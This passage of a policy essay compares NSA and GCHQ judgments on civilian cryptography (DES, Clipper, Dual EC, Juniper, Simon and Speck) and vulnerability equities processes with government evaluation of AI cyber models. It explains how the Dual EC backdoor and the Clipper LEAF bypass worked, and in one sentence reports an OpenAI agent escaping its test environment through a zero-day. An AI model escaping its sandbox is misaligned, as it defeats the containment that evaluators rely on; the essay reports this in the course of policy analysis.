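But the rest of the evidence fits that suspicion badly. The NSA published its advice, so everyone else could follow it. The joint statement also urged industry to upgrade faster, and the agencies had made their assessment with the companies concerned, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, then publicly backed a rapid move to the new standards. An agency that wanted the world to keep its old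 encryption would be unlikely to encourage that move. There is also a good defensive reason not to name a weakened system before its users have replaced it.

Outsiders can check part of the reassurance themselves. That week Anthropic released papers, based on work by unreleased Claude models, about the mathematics behind two of the new quantum-resistant standards. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), the company says its main result is a method for quantum computers that is faster than earlier ones only when the keys are far larger than any in use. For keys of realistic size, it says, the method is much slower than existing ones. But the company has less long-term confidence in the type of mathematics both standards rely on.

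Independent cryptographers can test those claims line by line, but they can't test the government's verdict that way because the agencies have not said whether Anthropic's results were among the discoveries they assessed or what else the companies had shown them.

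## What happened when signals agencies judged civilian cryptography?

For half a century the NSA has advised on ciphers for banks, companies and civilian offices, and it designed some of them itself. Its two missions conflict here too, because a cipher that protects American bank transfers can also protect a foreign ministry's messages. These cases are the closest precedents for the agency's new role in AI, and most are old enough that we can compare what the agency said at the time with what later became public.

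### DES: a short key and strong tables

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, the civilian agency that later became NIST, began looking for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified data. It asked the NSA to help evaluate the candidates, chose a design from IBM, and adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

DES scrambles messages with a key of 56 bits (ones and zeros), so there are 2⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. Anyone can break it by trying every key. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 64-bit key would have taken 256 times as long to find.

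Critics suspected that the NSA had wanted a key short enough for its own computers to find by trying every possibility. They also suspected a hidden weakness in the S-boxes, eight tables that each take in six bits and output four. DES passes a message through these tables 16 times. The rest of the cipher is linear, so without the tables an attacker could write it as simple equations and solve them for the key. A flaw in the tables could therefore make DES insecure. IBM published the tables but not its reasons for choosing them. When researchers asked why at a workshop in 1977, IBM replied that the NSA had requested secrecy.

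The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated the NSA's role and published a four-page summary, *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978). The committee found that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes, but had not tampered with the design. Johnson's internal NSA history, *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, gives the agency a larger role. According to Johnson, the NSA worked closely with IBM to strengthen the cipher against every attack except trying all the keys, but it also pressed for a key of only 48 bits, and the two sides settled on 56.

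The explanation for the tables came out in 1994, when one of IBM's designers published their reasons. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, describes a method of attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a few known bits. Before each table, DES combines the message bits with key bits by an operation written ⊕, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Both messages meet the same key bits, so the key cancels out of the difference between them:

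(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

The attacker therefore doesn't need the key to know the difference that enters the first table. If the table usually turns that difference into one particular output difference, he can predict the difference that enters the next table, and so on through the cipher. When a pair of messages produces the difference he predicted, he can start to work out bits of the key.

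IBM's team knew about this attack by 1974 and chose tables that resisted it. For any given difference between two inputs to a table, 32 pairs of inputs are possible, and the designers allowed no more than eight of them to produce the same difference between outputs. When academics Eli Biham and Adi Shamir later discovered the method independently and tried it on DES, they needed about 160 trillion messages of their own choosing, far too many to get from a real target. After talks with the NSA, IBM had kept the attack secret because it worked on many other ciphers and the United States was ahead of other countries in using it.

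The secret behind the tables in DES made the cipher stronger, though critics had taken it for a weakness. Outsiders could read the whole cipher, but they did not understand why the tables were good until about 1990, and confirmation came only in 1994. Coppersmith warns readers that he helped design DES and has strong opinions about it, but Biham and Shamir's results support his account.

The short key is harder to excuse. A hidden flaw in the tables might have helped any clever enemy, whereas a short key mainly helps those who can afford enormous computers. In the 1970s, the NSA was the most likely to own one. That would explain why an agency with two missions might want strong tables and a short key. However, most of the scientists the Senate committee consulted thought DES was more than adequate for five to ten years, and the NSA itself recommended it to the Federal Reserve for money transfers.

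At a workshop in 1976, one scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try every DES key within a day. In 1998 a $250,000 machine found a key in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possibilities. Ten such machines could have tried every key in a day. By then DES had been in use for two decades, much longer than the scientists had vouched for it.

### Clipper: a review of one part

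In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a chip called Clipper for encrypting telephone calls. It used Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher with an 80-bit key. Before two chips could communicate, each had to send a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF), which contained an encrypted copy of the key for that call. Two government-approved bodies would each hold half of the information needed to decrypt that key and hand over their halves for an authorised wiretap.

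The public could not examine Skipjack, so NIST asked outside experts to do it on the public's behalf. The experts needed security clearances and could publish their conclusions but not how the cipher worked. NIST invited 11 people and six declined, according to *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe* (Gomes, 1993). One of the five who accepted was Walter Tuchman, who had helped develop DES at IBM.

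In *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, written after about five weeks of review, Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) found no significant risk that anyone could break Skipjack by a shortcut. Its key was 24 bits longer than that of DES. They calculated that if computing costs halved every 18 months, 36 years (24 × 1.5) would pass before searching Skipjack's keys cost as little as searching DES's keys did in 1993. They also concluded that the cipher's strength did not depend on keeping it secret. The government had other reasons for secrecy, including preventing people from building compatible devices without the wiretap feature.

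The review was only partly independent of the NSA. The reviewers ran their own tests and asked Martin Hellman, a cryptographer at Stanford, to suggest some, but they ran the main statistical tests on an NSA computer with help from NSA programmers. They acknowledged that they had no time for an evaluation on the scale of the NSA's own, so they concentrated on reviewing how the agency had designed and tested the cipher. Much of their confidence in the cipher therefore depended on trusting that the NSA had been diligent.

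Their review at that stage covered only one part of the system. They were briefed on the LEAF, the chips and key storage, but left their findings on these parts for a later report because the government was still designing some of the parts. Jim Bidzos, whose company sold a rival encryption system, told Gomes that there were "a million other places where you can do some funny business".

The flaw that made the front page of *The New York Times* the following year was in one of those other places. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, wondered how a chip could tell that the LEAF it received was genuine. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the NSA gave him sample cards containing a related chip and agreed that he could publish whatever he found. He found that the receiving chip relied on a 16-bit checksum, a short number computed from the rest of the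 data, so a random block of data had one chance in 65,536 of passing. A user could keep generating random blocks until one passed, then make calls that Skipjack fully protected and no wiretapper could decrypt.

The flaw Blaze found damaged the government's ability to eavesdrop but left users' privacy intact. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* made that point on June 2, 1994, and added that the search needed to exploit the flaw took too long to be practical for telephone calls. Blaze's draft had put the delay at 28 minutes. *A history of backdoors* (2015) quotes Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, defending the chip on similar grounds.

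NIST also released a technical fact sheet, which Ferguson (1994) reposted to a mailing list in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*. In it, NIST claimed that the designers had "fully understood" such attacks from the start, and said that industry had insisted on a LEAF of no more than 128 bits. The encrypted key took up 80 bits and the chip's identification number 32, which left 16. This account is plausible. If it is true, the government had promoted a wiretapping system without telling the public that a patient user could defeat it.

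The NSA published Skipjack in 1998, after the government had abandoned Clipper. Within a year, academics found a shortcut for breaking a version with 31 of its 32 rounds, but nobody has published a practical break of the full cipher. The five reviewers were therefore right about Skipjack, though its safety margin was narrow. Outsiders had to wait five years to check the reviewers' verdict. Blaze found the flaw in the LEAF in about a year because he had a card to experiment on.

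### Dual_EC_DRBG: two points and a secret number

Encryption depends on numbers that nobody can guess. Computers have few sources of true randomness, so they use a generator to stretch a short random seed into a long series of numbers. In June 2006 NIST published a standard containing four generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), which the NSA had supplied.

Dual EC uses two published points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*. As with the Windows certificates, multiplying a point by a number is easy but practically impossible to reverse. The generator keeps a secret number, *s*, called its state. It multiplies *Q* by *s* to make an output and *P* by *s* to make its next state.

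Suppose that whoever chose the two points first picked a secret number, *e*, and made sure that *P* = *e* × *Q*. Ordinary numbers show what that person can do:

| Step | On the curve | With ordinary numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish two points | *P* and *Q* | 21 and 7 |
| Keep their relation secret | *P* = *e* × *Q* | 21 = 3 × 7 |
| The generator starts with a secret state | *s* | 5 |
| It produces an output | *s* × *Q* | 5 × 7 = 35 |
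| It calculates its next state | *s* × *P* | 5 × 21 = 105 |
| The attacker multiplies the output by the secret | *e* × (*s* × *Q*) | 3 × 35 = 105 |

The attacker now has the generator's next state and can calculate every number that follows, without having learned the original 5. Anyone could do this with ordinary numbers, because dividing 21 by 7 is easy, but on the curve only someone who knows *e* can do it.

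The real generator outputs only one coordinate of each point and drops 16 bits of it, so the attacker has to try 65,536 possibilities and use a little more output to see which is right, which a computer can do quickly. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two computers exchange some random numbers openly and keep others as secret keys. If the website's server uses Dual EC, the attacker can take a number the server sends openly and work out the secret key it generates next.

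### What did the NSA and NIST know about Dual EC?

In October 2004 John Kelsey, a cryptographer at NIST, asked Don Johnson, a colleague on the project from the security company Entrust, where *Q* came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. He wrote that *Q* could also have come from a public procedure that gave nobody a secret number, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" that idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey said ten years later that he had missed the significance of the reply.

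*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces this exchange. It also quotes notes that Kelsey left in a draft of a related standard, asking one of "the NSA guys" to check a passage because he had reached "the limit of my competence". Members of the standards group learned of the possible back door in 2005. According to Kelsey's later account, the NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and already had devices that used them.

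NIST could have generated a new *Q* by the public procedure. Instead, it added an appendix on how users could choose their own points, but its rules denied government certification to anyone who did. Many companies need that certification to sell to the government.

Two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, gave the public warning in a short talk at a cryptography conference in August 2007. *On the Possibility of a Back Door* described experiments in which they replaced *Q* with a point of their own whose secret number they knew. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's state. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door and did not know whether the designer had the secret number. They proposed letting each user generate a random *Q* or cutting more bits from each output, either of which would have blocked the attack.

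The cryptographer Bruce Schneier publicised the warning that November in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, writing that the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor". NIST wrote to him that it was not withdrawing the generator because it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers. It should have required proof that nobody had them, because anyone who did would have no reason to leave evidence.

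Experts assumed that nobody would use Dual EC because the generator was slow and suspect. In September 2013, *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and ProPublica published reports based on documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA. According to the *Times*, internal memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST's certification records then showed that dozens of commercial products offered Dual EC, and it was the default in a widely used software library from RSA Security. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made it the default.

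Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive arm, gave a different account at a conference in May 2014. He said he had wanted the generator for the agency's own use and had expected everyone else to avoid it because it was ugly and slow. He had told NIST that others could choose their own points. He also said he had challenged critics to use their own points to show that the attack worked in real life, and added, "No one has done it yet."

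In fact, a team that included Bernstein and his co-authors had published such a demonstration the month before. The team put its own points into several products that encrypt web traffic and attacked each one. With a small group of computers, it recovered the generator's state in under three seconds for one RSA product and about an hour for another. Attacking Microsoft's version took one to three hours, depending on how much traffic the attacker had seen.

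George's account also fails to explain the payment to RSA or the ban on discussing a safer *Q*. Bernstein and colleagues knew of no public comment from the NSA on either. In 2015 the agency's director of research, Michael Wertheimer, called its failure to drop support for Dual EC after the warning "regrettable" but did not admit to a back door. Nobody outside the agency has shown that it has the secret number. But the emails, the payment and the reported memos together make a deliberate back door much more likely than an innocent mistake.

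### How NIST responded

In September 2013, NIST advised users to stop using Dual EC and reopened the standard for comment. NIST (2014) then removed the generator from the draft, about nine years after Kelsey's question.

NIST also asked an outside advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT), to find out what had gone wrong. The committee recruited a panel of experts and published its conclusions in July 2014 in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* attributes the failure to a lack of expertise inside NIST and too much trust in the NSA. In *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG*, Kelsey (2014) acknowledged "many reasons we should have rejected or modified" the generator.

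A 2002 federal law requires NIST and the NSA to consult each other, so the committee did not ask NIST to break with the agency. NIST could keep taking the NSA's advice, but "it must be in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted", according to Help Net Security's *NIST releases report on cryptography expertise*. In March 2016, NIST completed new procedures for developing standards.

In this case a civilian agency made the final decision, but that didn't protect anyone, because its staff couldn't check the mathematics and deferred to the people who could. CAISI or CISA would be in the same position if it had to approve NSA verdicts it couldn't check.

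### Somebody changes the lock at Juniper

A back door of this kind can also help someone other than its creator. In December 2015 the American network equipment maker Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the software that ran its NetScreen firewalls. Organisations used these firewalls to encrypt traffic between their offices.

Academic researchers reverse-engineered the software and found that Juniper had been using Dual EC with its own *Q*. The company had meant to pass the output through a second generator, which would have hidden it from an attacker, but because of a programming error the software skipped that step. In 2012 an intruder replaced Juniper's *Q* with another, and little else in the code had to change. If the intruder knew the secret number for the new *Q*, they could have read the encrypted traffic of any customer who installed the altered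 software.

Juniper restored its original point within days and later removed Dual EC altogether. The change had gone unnoticed for more than three years. The company has not publicly identified the intruder, though it told members of Congress in 2020 that it suspected a foreign government. Reuters reported that year that NSA officials had told Senator Ron Wyden's staff about a "lessons learned" report on the incident, and that the agency later said it could not find the report.

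The NSA had promoted Dual EC, a design in which one number determined who could eavesdrop, and somebody else changed that number in Juniper's code. It is unclear whether the NSA asked Juniper to adopt Dual EC or could read the traffic using the original number. The change harmed the agency's defensive mission even if the design had never helped its offensive one. The theft of EternalBlue, an NSA exploit that later spread around the world, also harmed the defensive mission.

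### Simon and Speck: the price of distrust

Dual EC had also become an international standard. In 2003 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was well advanced on its own standard for random number generators when the American delegation objected to the whole draft. The delegation supplied a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC, and ISO published a version of it in 2005. Ten years later, ISO delegates were less trusting of American proposals.

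In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two fast, simple ciphers for small devices, such as sensors, that lack the power for heavier encryption. It proposed them to ISO the following year. Reuters reported in 2017 that delegates from several American allies, including Germany, Japan and Israel, were resisting. Some cited the Snowden documents, and others complained that the NSA would not properly explain its design choices. The agency replied that it firmly believed the ciphers were secure and that academics had studied them for years. It withdrew all but the strongest versions and published some notes on the design, but the ISO group dropped both ciphers in April 2018.

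This time outsiders had the complete designs, which contain no unexplained pair of points like those in Dual EC. Outsiders have broken weakened versions of the ciphers but have published no practical attack on the full versions. The delegates may well have rejected two sound ciphers. A different ISO committee, which deals with radio tags, accepted both later that year.

But the delegates had reason to be cautious. DES had shown that the NSA might know of an attack some 15 years before academics did, so a few years of failed attempts to break a cipher were weaker evidence than usual that it was secure. After Dual EC, the agency's assurances could not make up for that. This distrust also hurt the NSA, which could not get its allies to accept ciphers it apparently considered safe. They might also doubt the agency if it told them that an AI model was safe.

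### How far does this apply to AI models?

The NSA designed Skipjack, Simon and Speck, and supplied Dual EC, so it was judging its own work. Companies build the AI models, so when the agency evaluates one, its position is closer to that of GCHQ's experts when they inspect Huawei's telecoms equipment. It has no design of its own to defend, and its verdict can't contain a secret number that gives it lasting access to other people's messages, as a standard can.

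Outsiders can also check a verdict on a model by testing the model. Suppose the director decides that a model is not dangerous, and its developer releases it. Companies, academics and foreign testing bodies can then ask it to break into the hospitals' router. If it does so easily, they can see that the verdict was too lenient without a leaked NSA document, as long as they know the verdict and allow for differences in tools and attempts.

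A verdict that is too severe is harder to catch. If the developer withholds the model from the public because of the verdict, most of the people who might have shown that it was harmless never get to try it. Like Skipjack's critics before 1998, they have to rely on whoever the government allows in. An agency with an interest in keeping a tool to itself could make this error with the least risk of being caught.

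But the NSA helped create the benchmark, which is as secret as Skipjack was. Cleared outsiders could examine it, as the five reviewers did with Skipjack. The Clipper case suggests that they should look at more than the hacking tasks, because the tasks could be sound even if someone had moved a threshold after seeing the scores.

The truth about an AI evaluation also has to come out much sooner. Users of DES needed a cipher that would last for years, so an explanation was still somewhat useful to them in 1994. AI developers now replace their leading models within months. If outsiders had to wait nine years to learn that a verdict was wrong, as they did with Dual EC, the people it had harmed would already be using other models.

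## What happens to the software flaws a model finds during a test?

An AI cyber evaluation can reveal software flaws as well as produce a verdict on the model. If the NSA tests a new model on the hospitals' router software and the model finds the mistake in the login page, the agency now knows of another zero-day. Even if its verdict on the model is fair, somebody still has to decide whether to tell the router's maker.

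### How a test yields a zero-day

Many hacking tests use flaws that software makers patched long ago. The evaluator gives the model an out-of-date copy of the program and already knows the answer, which makes marking easy. But many old flaws are described online, and a model trained on those descriptions may recall a flaw without being able to find a new one. The surest way to test whether a model can find new flaws is to give it current software. If it succeeds, it has found a zero-day. The tester then has to run the attack to rule out a false alarm, so a confirmed result usually includes an exploit.

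Models also find zero-days when nobody is looking for them. Designers build an imitation hospital network from ordinary commercial products, so a model may get in through a flaw they didn't plant. It may even attack the test equipment. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"*, quotes a Hugging Face timeline in which OpenAI's agent escaped from its test environment in July through a zero-day in a program that fetched software packages.

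Tests on real networks have the same effect. IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) recounts one such exercise, in which Mythos was tested on government systems. If only the government uses a program, the agencies can fix a flaw in it without giving anything up, but a flaw in a commercial product leaves them with the same choice as the router did.

Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command who now works at the consultancy PwC, raised the problem within days of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April. She told Nextgov/FCW that such models had huge potential for the government's offensive hackers (*Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations*, 2026). But she expected "a real equity conversation", because a country that exploits a flaw in an adversary's network must also be able to defend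 its own critical infrastructure against the same flaw. US officials use "equity" to mean an agency's stake in a flaw, whereas GCHQ uses it to mean the flaw itself.

### The American equities process

Since 2010 the United States has had a written procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose a flaw to the product's maker or keep it for intelligence use. The government kept the process secret until 2014. That year, Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known for at least two years about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that encrypts web traffic. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) denied this and revealed the process to show that the government leaned towards disclosure. Zetter, in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, found that agencies had failed to follow the process for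 its first three years. Michael Daniel, President Obama's former cybersecurity adviser, told her that only the NSA had been reviewing the flaws it knew of, and that it had done so internally.

The US government published a revised charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, in November 2017. Its stated main aim is to protect the public and the country's infrastructure by disclosing flaws, unless an agency has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using one. The review board that decides has members from ten departments and agencies: the White House budget office, ODNI, the CIA and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and Defense (now War). The NSA and Cyber Command take part through the Defense Department. The NSA also runs the secretariat, which receives and circulates each case, and an official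 at the National Security Council oversees the process.

If an NSA analyst found the flaw in the router, the case would go through these steps:

1. The NSA sends the secretariat a description of the flaw and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other members, who have five to say how each choice would affect their work.
3. If they disagree, their experts discuss the case and the board tries to reach a consensus. If it can't, the members vote.
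4. An agency with a stake in the flaw can contest the result through the National Security Council.
5. If the board decides to disclose, the NSA has seven business days to do it. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it reconsiders each year. It also has to reconsider within one business day of learning that criminals or foreign hackers are exploiting the flaw.

The board has some options between the two extremes. Zetter mentions that it can limit how agencies use the exploit or warn only selected organisations.

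The board's members are supposed to consider how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. They weigh this against the intelligence they would lose and whether they could get it another way. They also consider the harm to American companies and alliances if the secret came out. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, doubts that anyone can estimate the risk reliably. She told Zetter that Microsoft itself struggles to find out which medical devices and banking machines contain a given piece of its code. The risk to hospitals would be hard to estimate for the same reason. The health department has no seat on the board, so Homeland Security, which includes CISA, would have to speak for the hospitals.

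Under an exception to the process, the board doesn't review flaws that an agency buys from a company under a nondisclosure agreement, or that a foreign government shares under a similar one. The agency has to tell the board how many flaws it has left out, but the software's maker may never hear of them. The FBI bought a way into the iPhone of a dead gunman in San Bernardino, California, and disclosed no details of the flaw, according to The Intercept's *Ex-White House Officials Criticize Vague Rules Around Disclosure of Hacking Tools* (2016). The FBI said at the time that it had bought the use of the method but not the technical details, so it had nothing to submit.

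The law requires only the reporting to Congress. An administration can change the rest, including the preference for disclosure, but it must notify the congressional intelligence committees. Jason Healey of Columbia University told Zetter that he could easily imagine the Trump administration making secrecy the default.

### GCHQ's equities process

GCHQ and the NCSC published the British process in November 2018. Like the American one, it starts from a presumption that the agency will disclose a flaw, and GCHQ needs "a clear and overriding national security benefit" to keep one. Tech Monitor sets out the three bodies involved:

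| Body | Who sits on it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Equities Technical Panel | Experts from the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC | Examines the flaw first |
| Equity Board | GCHQ, with other departments "as required"; a senior civil servant, usually from the NCSC, chairs it | Considers cases that need a further decision |
| Equities Oversight Committee | The NCSC's chief executive chairs it | Checks that the process is working and advises on the hardest cases |

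They ask questions similar to the American ones: how much GCHQ relies on the flaw, whether disclosing it would expose other operations, how likely somebody else is to find it, and whether users could protect themselves by changing a setting, without waiting for a patch. GCHQ reviews each decision within twelve months, or sooner if new evidence appears, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*.

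In Britain, an official from the defensive side usually chairs the meetings, whereas the NSA serves as the American board's secretariat. But the British chair and most of the others at the meetings work for the intelligence agencies. In *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an alliance of technology companies, objects because it wanted seats for industry and for groups that represent the public. SecurityWeek similarly notes that in both countries only government bodies decide.

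Ian Levy, the NCSC's technical director at the time, thought an NCSC more distant from GCHQ would be worse for the public. In Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, he argues that the intelligence agencies would keep looking for flaws, and that a separate NCSC would be much less likely to see them or influence what happened to them. He is probably right that a defender who never hears of a flaw can't argue for disclosing it. But a rule could require GCHQ to show the flaws it finds to a separate body, as the American process requires the NSA to show them to Homeland Security.

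Britain has one safeguard that the American process lacks. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees the agencies' use of surveillance powers, also reviews GCHQ's decisions on flaws. According to *The Equities Process*, published by the commissioner's office, he began doing this at the request of GCHQ's director, and regulations have given the role a legal basis since December 2022. His inspectors were briefed at GCHQ twice in 2019 and watched the Equity Board at work. They can read the secret file on a flaw that GCHQ decides not to disclose. In the United States, the only outsiders who can do this are some members of Congress and their staff, and even they may see only totals.

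### What the official figures leave out

The American government has released one annual figure. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* records that agencies disclosed 39 vulnerabilities through the process in fiscal 2023. The board had considered 29 of them for the first time, and had kept the other ten secret after considering them in an earlier year. The law also requires ODNI to report how many of the disclosed vulnerabilities the makers then patched. ODNI lists that number as "unknown" because the intelligence agencies don't collect the information.

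The law requires such reports from 2018 onwards, but when Zetter was writing, ODNI had made only this one public. It leaves out how many flaws the board kept, how many never reached the board because of an agreement with a seller, and how long the agencies had used the ten older flaws. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the report, told Zetter that the public also doesn't know how often offensive agencies outvote defensive ones.

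Officials have previously said that the government discloses more than 90% of the flaws that go through review. If that was still true of the 29 new disclosures in 2023, the board kept only about three new flaws that year. But the percentage doesn't account for how serious each flaw is. An agency that disclosed 45 flaws that could crash an office printer and kept five that gave access to the hospitals' router would also have disclosed 90%. The total also excludes flaws covered by nondisclosure agreements, so agencies could buy many flaws from private sellers under those agreements without changing the percentage.

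British figures also leave out the flaws that were kept secret. GCHQ said in 2016 that it had disclosed more than 20 vulnerabilities so far that year, including some in Firefox and Apple's operating systems, according to Security Affairs' *The British GCHQ has disclosed dozens vulnerabilities this year* (2016). In 2018 Microsoft ranked the NCSC among the five most productive finders of flaws in its reward programme. These disclosures help the public, but we can't tell how GCHQ balances its two missions without knowing how many flaws it kept and how serious they were.

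### EternalBlue

The best-known flaw that an intelligence agency kept secret was in the part of Windows that lets computers share files and printers. The NSA's exploit for it, EternalBlue, could take over a machine without its user clicking on anything. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years. Early versions crashed so many computers that staff called it EternalBlueScreen, after the blue error screen in Windows. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to hide from Microsoft, but former employees described the intelligence it produced as extraordinary.

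In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing and selling hacking tools stolen from the NSA. Lawfare describes what followed as a reasonable policy in action. The group's auction listed the tools by name, so the NSA could see that EternalBlue was among them and told Microsoft. Microsoft issued a patch on March 14, 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit.

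The patch didn't reach everyone in time. On May 12 a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locking their files and demanding a ransom. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and the American and British governments later blamed North Korea. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts, which run the hospitals, and nearly 600 family doctors' practices. It also reported an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. The health department later estimated that the attack cost the service £92 million, with £19 million for lost patient care and most of the rest for repairing computer systems. In June Russian hackers used EternalBlue in an even more destructive attack, NotPetya. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, says in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National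 Power* that it probably caused more than $10 billion in damage.

Tech Monitor quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, citing WannaCry as an example of why governments shouldn't stockpile vulnerabilities. The NSA's defenders can reply that the hospitals had two months to install a patch and that nobody can put a value on the attacks the intelligence may have prevented. But if the agency had told Microsoft five years earlier, far more computers would have been safe by 2017, and the exploit would have been much less useful to anyone who stole it.

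The usual argument for keeping a software flaw secret is that "nobody but us" can use it, an idea that American officials shorten to NOBUS. Lawfare recommends keeping a flaw secret while that holds and disclosing it at the first sign that it doesn't, but by then somebody else may already be using it. The NSA can lose its exclusive use overnight without a rival rediscovering the flaw, because someone may steal the exploit or a careful target may record an attack and copy it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had been attacking others with versions of some of the NSA's tools since March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers appeared.

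### How often does somebody else find the same flaw?

The rediscovery rate is the share of flaws kept secret that someone else finds independently within a given time. The lower the rate, the safer it is to keep a flaw secret. Two well-known estimates from 2017 differ by a factor of about three.

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND examined more than 200 zero-days from 2002 to 2016 and checked which had since become public. Their data came from a private group that wrote exploits. An exploit lasted nearly seven years on average. Within a year, someone else found and published about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical stockpile.

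*Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, uses software makers' records of reported flaws. If two people report the same flaw separately, the maker marks the second report as a duplicate. The paper covers more than 4,300 flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone operating system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. Between 15% and 20% of these flaws had at least one duplicate within a year.

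| Study | Data | Method | Rediscovered within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | About 200 zero-days from one group of exploit writers | Check whether others made the flaw public | About 5.7% |
| Herr, Schneier and Morris | More than 4,300 flaws in widely used software | Count duplicate reports | 15–20% |

The flaws RAND studied are more like the ones a spy agency keeps, since professionals chose them for attack. But a foreign service that found the same flaw would also keep it secret, and RAND had no way to count that, so its figure is closer to a minimum. Herr and his colleagues studied programs whose makers reward people for reporting flaws, so many people search the same code and often find the same mistakes. Fewer people search a router's login page, so duplicate discoveries may be less common there. However, people stop reporting a flaw once the maker has fixed it, which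 hides some duplicates that would have appeared later.

### What AI does to the odds

If the yearly rediscovery rate *r* stays constant, the chance that nobody else has found a flaw after *t* years is

(1 − *r*)ᵗ

At a rate of 20%, for example, the chance after three years is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

| Rediscovery rate per year | Still unshared after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
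|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 94% | 84% | 75% |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 3% |

The 50% rate is an assumption about a world where many people have capable models, and nobody has measured it. At that rate, if an agency kept a flaw for five years, as the NSA kept EternalBlue's, somebody else would almost certainly have found it too. A yearly review would be far too slow, because others would find about 5.6% of the flaws every month, roughly as many as RAND's rate implies for a whole year.

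People find the easier flaws first, so those that survive several years are less likely to be rediscovered than the table suggests. But even a low rate adds up across a stockpile. If an agency keeps 20 flaws and each has a 5.7% chance of being rediscovered within a year, the chance that somebody finds at least one in that time is about 69%. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*, inspectors thought GCHQ considered individual decisions carefully but questioned whether it assessed the combined risk of all the flaws it kept.

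There are good reasons to expect AI to raise the rate at which people independently find the same flaws. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests that a single zero-day may lose strategic value as this happens. Defenders are already finding more flaws. Microsoft fixed a record 570 vulnerabilities in July 2026, about 620 in August and about 972 in September. Schneier attributes the surge to AI and expects the number to keep rising, then fall as the models run out of flaws to find.

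But more discoveries don't necessarily mean more rediscoveries. Suppose human experts could find 100 flaws in the router's software, and outsiders find five of them in a year. If the agency's flaw is as easy to find as the rest, it has a 5% chance of being among the five. If AI helps outsiders find 50 of the 100, the chance rises to 50%. But AI may also make another 900 flaws possible to find. If the outsiders' 50 finds were a random sample of all 1,000, the chance would fall back to 5%. The sample probably wouldn't be random, because models trained on similar data are likely to find similar flaws first. That would make rediscovery more common, especially among people who use the same model.

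AI also makes each flaw easier to replace. According to IAPS, a country with enough computing power could search a target's software for flaws when it needed them, instead of keeping a stockpile. If the NSA can find another way into the foreign ministry next week, it loses less by telling the router's maker about this one. The hospitals also gain less from one patch if many flaws remain, although every patch removes a flaw that a criminal might have used.

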